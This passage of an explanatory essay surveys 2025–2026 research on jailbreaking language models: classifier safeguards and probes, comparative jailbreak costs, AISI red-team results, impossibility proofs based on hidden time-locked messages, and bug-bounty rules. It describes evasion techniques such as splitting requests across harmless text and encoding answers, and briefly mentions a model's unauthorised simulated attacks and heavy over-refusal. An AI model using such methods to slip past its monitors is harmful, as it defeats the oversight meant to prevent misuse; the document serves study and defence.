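The system that withstood these attackers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues built a second version with smaller models, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. It refused more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

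The second version was usable, but it covered only chemical weapons and had faced only automated attacks. The bounty hunters attacked only the first version, which resisted them but was unusable. The paper therefore did not show that a single system was both usable and resistant to skilled people. When the team applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

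Replaying some of the attackers' prompts showed roughly what each layer contributed. With no safeguards, about 16% of the prompts produced a harmful answer. This figure is low because attackers had often reworded the questions until little harm was left in them. Refusal training reduced the share only to 14%. An input classifier brought it to 2%, and adding an output classifier brought it to 0.5%.

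### Reading the question with the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in this design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text, so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had read the question would understand it. In the bookshop, a customer might tell the assistant to refer to each suspect by the name of a flower. An output filter that checks only the answer would then miss that "It was the tulip" names the culprit.

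The 2025 design had separate input and output classifiers, but neither received the question and the answer together, which is the weakness behind the disguise proof. Anthropic addressed this with an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the reply alongside the conversation that led to it. The disguise proof doesn't apply to this classifier because it is a form of global censorship.

Disguises can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. This model therefore fell well short of the flawless transformation in the disguise proof, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

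Anthropic's team compared four systems, again with paid attackers but now with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused |
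|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first row is a newer implementation of the 2025 design, with thresholds set for everyday use. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got it to answer all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. No one had found a jailbreak that got the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, to answer all ten of its questions. The comparison suggests that some of the prototype's strength came from refusing so much, but changes in the questions and models may also explain part of the difference.

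The production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the most impressive of the four. In about 1,736 hours of attacks nobody got all eight answers at half detail. The savings come mainly from a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers the guarded model already computes while it writes. If ψₜ is the list of these numbers at token t, the probe calculates

$$p_t=\sigma(w^{\top}\psi_t+b),$$

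which means that it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability. During training the team averages the total over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't condemn a reply. For one open model, a probe of this kind takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

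The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger exchange classifier. The system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The internal signals that Glukhov and colleagues had set aside are therefore useful alongside the classifier.

The comparison between the systems is less certain than the rates suggest. Attackers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the 2025 design and the production system combined, and sent 22% of their queries to the production system. If the two were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the production system. The attackers' skill and the bounty rules also varied between tests. The reductions in cost are much better established than the gain in robustness.

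A bounty also reaches only some of the people who might attack. No participant found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer every question, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it through substantial effort and with automated tools.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Even when a filter blocks only a small share of harmless chats, nearly all the chats it blocks can be harmless. If 100 of a provider's 10 million chats are malicious, a filter that blocks 95% of those and 0.1% of the rest will block 95 malicious chats and about 10,000 harmless ones.

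| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious chats | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 innocent chats | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

The share of blocked chats that are malicious is

$$\frac{95}{95+10{,}000}\approx 0.9\%.$$

More than 99% of blocked users have done nothing wrong. Halving the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.05% prevents about 5,000 of them from being blocked, but less than 2% of blocked chats are then malicious. For that share to reach half, the filter could block only about one in 105,000 innocent chats.

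The harm from a false flag depends on what the provider does next. A user who gets an unnecessary refusal may only be annoyed, but a provider that closed an account after every flag would punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so chemists encounter them more often than novelists do.

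A two-stage design eases the problem, because a first check that uses little compute can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. The second check helps only if it can recognise the first one's mistakes. The 95% is the least reliable figure in the example, because it describes the attacks the developers tested. Attackers who adapt to the filter may get through far more often.

### The price of finding a jailbreak

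Figures from different developers are hard to compare because each tests its own system against its own attacks. To address this, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on four companies' leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

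| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The experts did not tailor their attacks to particular models. The two methods' success rates were strongly correlated across models and domains (rank correlation 0.93), so the experts mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had also found.

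If a share p of random attacks is universal and each costs c dollars to test, an attacker should expect to need about 1/p attempts to find one, at a total cost of c/p dollars. That is roughly 16 attempts for Grok and 56 for Gemini. (Timm and colleagues also correct for near-duplicate attacks.) Where the search found nothing, it gives only an upper limit on p, and so only a minimum for the expected cost. For example, if p were 0.3%, 1,000 attacks would still all fail about 5% of the time. If those 1,000 attacks were a fair sample of 100 million combinations, a p of 0.3% would mean that 300,000 universal jailbreaks exist.

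Cost is an attractive measure because, unlike an attack success rate alone, it relates a safeguard to the attacker's resources. Security engineers often think about locks and ciphers this way. But the dollar figure applies to someone who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. Only the first attacker has to pay it, because anyone can copy a universal jailbreak once its finder publishes it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, accordingly calls the results a floor and "not a clean bill of health".

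Timm and colleagues also propose a Minimal Standard, under which no known or easily discovered attack built from their blocks should reliably get help with weapons or cyberattacks. They argue that developers can meet it with defences that others have already published and deployed, such as independent filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals. A model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but failing it means the model is weaker than it needs to be.

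The results are good evidence that engineering makes a difference, since both models that held up have layers of trained safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a design much like Anthropic's, in which classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and pause a suspicious reply while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests without these outer layers, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so the newer model's refusal training doesn't seem much stronger. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

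Newer models aren't always safer. The expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but they found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3 in every other domain. An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can also switch to a weaker product. If the attacker needs only one model, the overall protection is about as strong as the safeguards on the least protected model with the necessary knowledge.

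### Why another tester got through

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a very different result for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model used tools, and they didn't appear to reduce its skill. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported.

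FAR.AI's search also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the previous model. But according to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided for testing. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

The two testers' results are compatible because their attackers worked under different constraints. Timm and colleagues excluded "dynamic" attacks, which change in response to the model's replies, so every attack they ran was fixed in advance, including its follow-up messages. AISI's testers had hours to develop an attack and could learn from their failures.

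The testers may also have faced different safeguards. AISI attacked versions of GPT-5.6 Sol from before its launch on 9 July, while FAR.AI's results date from the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had dealt with the attacks it knew about. These fixes could have blocked some of the attacks that FAR.AI tried. There is less reason to expect that AISI would fail in another round, since it had succeeded in every earlier one.

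Adaptive tests have defeated published defences before. Rando and colleagues cite several whose original evaluations overstated their robustness. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI's results also show how much the dollar figure depends on the type of attacker. If an expert charges $200 an hour, six hours' work costs $1,200, less than a tenth of the minimum that FAR.AI estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is rough, because the six hours were for GPT-5.5 and few people have the skills of AISI's testers. A fuller measure would give a separate cost for each kind of attacker, from someone copying attacks off a forum to a specialist team.

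Results for later models are scarce. By the end of October 2026, AISI's blog listed no test of jailbreak resistance for any model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its September entry on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, covers attacks the model carried out without authorisation in simulations, not users getting round its safeguards.

### Whether any of this is progress

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr doubt that researchers can tell whether the field is improving. They first published their argument in 2025 and retitled it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for the 2026 ICML conference. Rando and Carlini work at Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from inside the company with the best-documented defence.

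They first object that nobody has defined a successful jailbreak. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user gains nothing. Even people have trouble judging harm, because someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

The lack of any limit on attackers adds to the difficulty. With image classifiers, automated search reliably found the most damaging small change to a picture, so researchers could test a defence against something close to the strongest attack allowed. For language models, human experts still find better attacks than automated methods do, according to Rando and colleagues. A failed automated search is therefore weak evidence that a more inventive person would also fail.

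The evaluations are also circular, because researchers usually have one language model judge whether another's output is harmful. Suppose the bookshop's filter doesn't recognise "the man who trimmed the hedges did it" as a spoiler, and the judge the shop uses to measure leaks doesn't either. The sentence gets through, and the test records no leak. Rando and colleagues add that attackers can fool judges too, and that judges often count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, which overstates how many attacks succeed. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

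Anthropic's bounty addresses some of these objections. Anthropic fixed the questions and pass mark before the attacks began, and used motivated people instead of relying on automated search. But language models wrote the checklists and marked the answers, and attackers exploited the marking. Much like the pixel bound in image research, FAR.AI's fixed set of building blocks makes defences comparable without proving them secure against a stronger attacker.

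Other groups are trying to agree on what a good test should involve. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles, on the grounds that clear problem statements have often sped up progress in machine learning. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is no accepted way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them, so agreement still seems some way off.

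Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views, one of which is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to the real one. Researchers could have invented a limited version of jailbreaking that allowed only small changes to a sentence, but they chose not to. This is a fair explanation of why progress is slow, but it doesn't provide a way to measure that progress.

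Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image recognition errors, because an image classifier has to label each image correctly, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that mosaic prompting makes it hard even to define which outputs to prohibit. They also note that researchers once detected adversarial images from a network's internal signals, until newer attacks defeated the detectors. That history is a reason for caution about Anthropic's probes, although the production system doesn't rely on a probe alone.

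A third view is that no single layer is reliable, but several together may make failure rare enough. In *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article in The Spokesman-Review, an Anthropic spokesperson defends the company's safeguards by saying that an attacker who bypasses one layer has not bypassed the others. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss 0.25% if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 5% if the same attacks fool both. Cunningham and colleagues found encouraging evidence that probes and classifiers make different mistakes, though an attacker who knows about both will look for inputs that defeat them together.

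Rando and colleagues' main complaint about layered systems is that outsiders can't examine them properly. Anthropic left some details of its classifiers out of the 2025 paper to protect the system, and OpenAI keeps a fuller safeguards report internal for similar reasons. This secrecy may well slow attackers down, but it also means the public has to trust tests run by the companies and the few outsiders they give access to.

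The last opposing view is that newer models are harder to attack. Some long-standing pessimists have become more hopeful. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as a robustness specialist who until recently had little faith in effective defences against this kind of misuse. But Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, told the New York Times that determined people can still get past the safeguards, sometimes without much effort.

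Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but see hardly any improvement against the strongest attacks. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this distinction. Layered safeguards on the best-defended models stopped all 1,500 of FAR.AI's fixed attacks, and Anthropic's bounty hunters needed 30 hours to find one high-risk vulnerability in its production system. But AISI's specialists got past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in every round of testing before launch.

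## 2023 to 2026: proofs about imperfect models and weaker filters

AISI's testers may keep succeeding because the safeguards are immature, or because there is a limit that better engineering won't remove. The 2023 proofs don't settle which, since they concern filters that must never make a mistake. Other proofs assume something closer to practice, either a model that has learned to refuse but keeps some tendency to misbehave, or a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards.

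### Rare behaviour and the length of a prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved sources of text. Suppose the bookshop's model learned partly from discreet booksellers and partly from gossips who give away every ending. Write P₋ for the gossips' way of writing, P₊ for the booksellers', and α for the gossips' share before anyone types a prompt:

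$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

Refusal training makes α small. But the model tends to continue a text in the style it finds there, so a prompt s changes the shares. The new odds follow from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\text{share of }P_-}{\text{share of }P_+}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

If the gossips start with a share of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times likelier to come from a gossip than from a bookseller, the odds are even after three sentences. After five they are 10,000 to 1 in the gossips' favour.

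To turn this into a theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) and make two assumptions about the bad component. Its average score must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from the good component, so that each further sentence of its text raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β on average. Then for any ε > 0 some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and a length of

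$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\epsilon+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences is enough. In the bookshop β is about ln 100, or 4.6, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives 3.8 sentences. Training that makes gossip a thousand times rarer adds only 1.5 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

Generating n replies and releasing the best-behaved one adds just as little protection. It lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by (ln n)/β, so with 100 replies the bookshop's attacker needs one more sentence. Standing instructions placed before the user's message protect more, because the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as good text that the attacker has to outweigh.

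In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues claim the result for any behaviour with a non-zero probability, "within the limits of this framework", but the theorem's assumptions are stricter. For example, a model might reveal the murderer's name at random in one reply out of a million, whatever the prompt. No prompt can raise that probability, and the theorem doesn't apply because the model has no component that keeps misbehaving once it has started.

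Real models respond to context far more than that. Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, using a second model as a stand-in for the bad component. Prompts of about three sentences were enough to shift the chat model's behaviour. But the trait was mild (a lack of agreeableness), and the theorem covers only the next sentence of the reply, whereas a long, accurate answer about weapons would require a much larger change in behaviour.

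In the same experiments, the estimated β was five times larger in the chat model than in the version without refusal training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which makes it easier to elicit. If training doubled ln(1/α) and multiplied β by five, the main term in the formula would shrink to two fifths of its former size.

These prompts work because they are likely in gossip and unlikely in a bookseller's prose, so a filter that can distinguish the two styles has a good chance of spotting them. A group of cryptographers and statisticians has since shown that a dangerous prompt can, in principle, look entirely ordinary.

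### Time-lock puzzles

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, build their proof on a cryptographic tool from 1996. A time-lock puzzle is a puzzle that its maker can produce quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation, however many processors they use. The original version, by Ronald Rivest and colleagues, asks for

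$$f(n,r)=r^{(2^t)}\bmod n,$$

the remainder when n divides r raised to the power 2ᵗ. The number n is the product of two secret primes. A solver has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times, while the maker can use the primes to take a shortcut.

With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. A real puzzle uses a number so large that solvers cannot find its factors. Cryptographers assume, but have not proved, that solvers have no faster route. The security of online banking also depends on unproved assumptions of this kind.

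### A filter with less time than the model

In the theorem on input filters, whoever builds the filter may test the model on any prompts while training it, but the filter has no access to the model's parameters when it is in use. Innocent prompts come from a generator G with high entropy, which means that it can produce very many different ones. The filter has to let nearly all of these through. For any such G, Ball and colleagues prove that there are a model M′ and a second generator G′, about as fast as G, with two properties:

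- prompts from G′ lead M′ to produce harmful outputs;
- if time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G.

The proof depends on the random choices behind ordinary wording. Customers can ask about opening hours in thousands of ways, and a program that imitates them uses random bits to pick one. G′ replaces those bits with a locked message that looks just as random to anyone without the time to unlock it, so the prompt still reads like a customer's question. A filter that could detect the difference could also distinguish a locked message from random bits faster than the assumption allows. M′ has enough time to find the message, unlock it and obey it. If there is no message, M′ answers the question normally.

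High entropy matters because the choice of question has to encode the message. If the shop accepted only ten questions, that choice could carry just over three bits, and the filter could check each question against a list.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026, ICLR version) addresses the case that the disguise proof left open, in which a filter reads the whole exchange but is much weaker than the model. Unlike Glukhov and colleagues' result, it doesn't require the user and the model to share a secret, because the model has enough time to read the message and the filter doesn't. Refusing text that the filter can't read doesn't help, since the prompt itself is readable.

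A filter could also reword every prompt to scramble anything hidden in the wording. Ball and colleagues show that this fails if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a text) can survive the kind of rewording the filter uses. They add that no known watermark survives every kind, so a thorough enough paraphrase might still work.

M′ is the contrived part. No bookshop would build an assistant that searches its customers' phrasing for locked orders, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour is deliberately pathological. They reply that an outside body may have to filter a model it cannot inspect, so its filter should work for any model, including a badly built or malicious one. One counterexample is enough to rule out such a filter. A provider that guards its own model is better placed, because it trained the model and can examine it. With an ordinary model, the prompt would also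 have to indicate that there is something to unlock, which a filter could detect.

The gap in computing power between the filter and the model is the realistic part. Providers keep filters small because large ones add delay and cost. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 4, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Ball and colleagues also report that filters in current use miss some prompts that the models behind them can interpret.

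Even so, a difference in size between the filter and the model may not create the gap that the theorem requires. If the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem typically covers filters that run for tᵋ steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. For a puzzle of a trillion steps, that means filters with a millionth of the puzzle's running time if ε = 0.5, or about a sixteenth if ε = 0.9. The theorem may not cover a filter that uses only somewhat less computation than the model. The length of a time-lock puzzle is also measured in steps that have to happen one after another, whereas much of a larger model's extra work happens in parallel. The relevant gap seems more likely to exist between a filter that reads a prompt once and a model that reasons at length before it answers.

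### Harm that appears only later

M′ writes its harmful answer in plain language, so an output filter might still catch it. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build wherever harm is easy to recognise. Their second theorem covers harm that is harder to recognise, such as a complex business plan that saves money by subtly steering the firm away from certain clients.

This time the filter receives both the prompt and the answer, and it may run longer than the model. But the proof assumes a measure of harm that neither the filter nor the model can evaluate while running. The measure represents the answer's later effects in the world, and it may take far longer to compute than either has time for. Under this assumption, for every harmless model M and every prompt x, there exist another model M′ and a harm measure H′ such that H′ counts the outputs of M′ on harmful requests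 as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from M's normal answers to x. The puzzle is now embedded in the random choices that determine the answer's wording, and solving it takes exponentially longer than running M.

So the proof constructs the standard of harm as well as the model. In the bookshop, H′ might count a friendly reply about roses as a spoiler because someone could extract the murderer's name from its phrasing after an immense calculation. If the calculation would take a customer centuries, the shop has leaked nothing. A customer might more plausibly spend a week decoding a reply that the shop had one second to check. Ball and colleagues similarly state that output filters fail if they have less computing power than the people who receive the outputs. For a jailbreak, though, the model would still have to hide the message in its reply.

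### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the much broader claim that every finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in 2026, and NIST promoted it in June as a mathematical proof that no AI system can ever be completely secure against such prompts.

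The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks. It is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless words. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. For a prompt x in Γ, Vassilev considers the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many x.

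A program can search through all blocked prompts and all proofs and print the first x for which the checker accepts the statement. As n grows, the program gets longer only because it must contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits (20 bits when n is a million). For large n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would print a prompt that no program shorter than n bits can print, which is a contradiction. So the search never succeeds, and some true statements have no proof that the checker accepts.

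Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that does not follow. The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed and has no bearing on whether it is harmful. The prompt in question also belongs to Γ, so the policy already blocks it. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to its checker too, yet no prompt gets through.

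Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further problem. A program can always print x by containing a copy of it, so the statement can be true only if n is less than roughly the length of x. A prompt of a million tokens is about four million characters, or 32 million bits. But the search program has to include the guardrail whose blocked prompts it goes through, and a trained filter with eight billion parameters takes up billions of bits. The program is then longer than any usable n, and the contradiction never arises. (The proof also counts a case in which the statement is false as confirming a theorem about truths.)

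Vassilev may well be right about any filter that lets people write freely, but the evidence for that is the record of successful attacks. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses related mathematics to argue more narrowly that a fixed verifier that certifies only compliant cases cannot certify all of them once they are complex enough. Such a verifier errs by rejecting safe cases rather than by letting attacks through.

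Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on his proof. He told NIST that developers should search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one, and plan to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is an "economic equilibrium" in which finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford. This is standard security thinking, and it treats a jailbreak much like a zero-day, a software flaw its maker doesn't yet know about. He notes that finding and using zero-days in conventional software has often required a state's resources. He expects language models to be harder to defend because ordinary language gives attackers so many ways to hide what they want.

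### A checker that people can verify, or one that understands

Security engineers want the component that enforces a rule to be small, so that people can verify it. Ball and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about filters. They argue that judgement cannot be separated from intelligence, and that safety requires about as much computing power as the model itself, plus access to its internals. If they are right, a small external checker is the wrong tool for deciding what a text means.

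The alternative is hard to verify because nobody can inspect a large model's parameters and confirm that it will always refuse. Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns this kind of trained restraint. A separate filter as capable as the model has the same problem. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would align such a filter, and why its owner wouldn't use it in place of the model.

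The conflict is sharper for some rules than for others. Even if a hidden instruction gets past every filter and takes control of the bookshop's email assistant, the rule that mail may go only to addresses in the manager's address book still holds, and checking it gets no harder as the assistant becomes more intelligent. Ball and colleagues' result concerns checkers that have to recognise harmful meaning, which providers need when the answer itself is the harm.

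Hasan suggests a partial solution for rules that can be stated formally. The capable system supplies a proof with each output, and a simple checker only has to verify the proof. The bookshop's model could write a program together with a proof that it never prints "gardener", and a small verifier could check each step without being able to find the proof itself. This looks hopeless for prose at present, because nobody knows how to write a proof that a paragraph about garden chemicals will not help a poisoner.

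Anthropic's linear probe is a different compromise. It is small, but Ball and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it because it has access to the guarded model's internals. But its weights come from training, so it has good test results rather than the verification a reference monitor would offer.

### Existence and price

Every combination lock has a combination that opens it. A thief who tries one every five seconds needs at most 14 hours to open a four-digit lock and 58 days to open a six-digit lock. Knowing that an opening combination exists doesn't help someone choose between the two locks, because that is true of both.

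The same reply applies to proofs that some jailbreak exists. Wolf and colleagues limit the length of the prompt, but not the computation needed to find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible prompts of 60 tokens. Their proof finds a suitable one by drawing text from the bad component, which they acknowledge is not accessible in real applications. This is weak protection, since their stand-in for that component worked on Llama 2. Ball and colleagues do show that their attack needs little computation, since G′ runs about as fast as G, but the model it attacks exists only in the proof. Vassilev acknowledges that his argument doesn't give attackers a method. All of these results could hold whether a jailbreak cost $58, as FAR.AI estimated for Grok 4.5, or more than any attacker could afford.

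Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, through a type of flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. The effort an attack requires can fall quickly when somebody finds a practical method, which is a good reason to keep measuring it. But the example is selective, because other theoretical weaknesses have stayed theoretical. In 2011 cryptographers published an attack on AES, the standard cipher, that is about four times faster than trying every key but still far too slow to use.

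## 2025 to 2026: whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

A provider that expects people to keep finding jailbreaks has to decide what to do with each report. For flaws in ordinary software, many companies run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report a flaw privately, and use a shared severity scale to decide what to fix first. The developers of the leading models disagree about how far to treat jailbreaks the same way.

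### Which reports earn money

Suppose the bookshop receives two reports. In one, a line hidden in a stranger's email makes the manager's assistant send out the customer list. In the other, a customer gets the shop's assistant to name the murderer. If the bookshop used Google's rules, only the first report could earn a reward.

Google opened a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. The top reward is $20,000 for "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes a product change another person's account or data. Bonuses for an unusually good or original report can raise this to $30,000. Google does not pay for jailbreaks that only produce prohibited content, and asks people to report those through the feedback tool in each product. This is largely because safety teams have to study trends across many such reports and may need a long time to change the model, which makes it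 hard to pay individuals quickly.

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it gave a more basic reason, arguing that safety problems in a model are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. It raised its top reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. But that year it also offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. In March 2026 it added a public safety bounty for abuses such as a third party's text taking over a user's agent, though this programme also excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

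Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot assistants. Under its severity classification for AI systems, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without that user clicking on anything, and one step lower if the user has to click. Microsoft pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker. Kumari reports in *Explained*, a primer in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, that Microsoft thinks severity should depend on consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than on the jailbreak technique alone.

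To test its classifiers, Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with weapons, offering up to $15,000 in the first bounty and up to $25,000 in a later round in 2025. In July 2026, it also opened a HackerOne channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks in its model Claude Fable 5. That channel is unpaid, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

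Google's and Microsoft's rules mostly reward reports in which someone other than the attacker could lose something. This fits how security engineers think about shared computers, where one user must not harm another. The rules leave out people who might later be harmed by a weapon or a cyberattack, because those people may have no account with the provider. OpenAI's and Anthropic's special bounties partly fill this gap for the worst harms. They also avoid OpenAI's objection that jailbreaks aren't discrete bugs, because an organiser who sets ten questions and a pass mark can tell when an attacker has succeeded.

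A company may refuse to pay for a jailbreak and still treat it as a vulnerability. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information on "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws", and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example. Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The bounty exclusions therefore seem to reflect what a company can assess and pay for at least as much as what it considers dangerous.

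### What a vulnerability record assumes

Most public records of software flaws belong to the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each flaw a number. A well-known example is Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021. It is a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to keep logs. Its record names the product, lists the affected versions and states that an attacker can run his own code on the victim's server. An administrator can check which version she has and remove the flaw by installing a corrected one. The CVE rules also call for separate numbers for flaws that engineers can fix independently.

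Some failures of AI safeguards fit this form. In Anthropic's first bounty, a bug in a specific piece of code let flagged replies continue, and a programmer could fix it without retraining any model.

Most jailbreaks are harder to classify as vulnerabilities. A jailbreak may work on models from several providers, so the flaw may not be confined to one product. Providers also change models without announcing it, which makes it hard to name the affected version. The defect itself is hard to locate, because a jailbreak may rely on an ability the provider wants the model to have, such as following unusual instructions.

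Repair is also less certain. A provider can close a report after training a model or filter to block the prompts in it, but the underlying weakness may remain. A reworded prompt may still get through, as AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 Sol suggests.

The harm also depends on how capable the model is. If a jailbreak gets a weak model to try to write malware, the result may be useless. If the provider moves the service to a much stronger model and the jailbreak still works, the same prompt becomes more dangerous.

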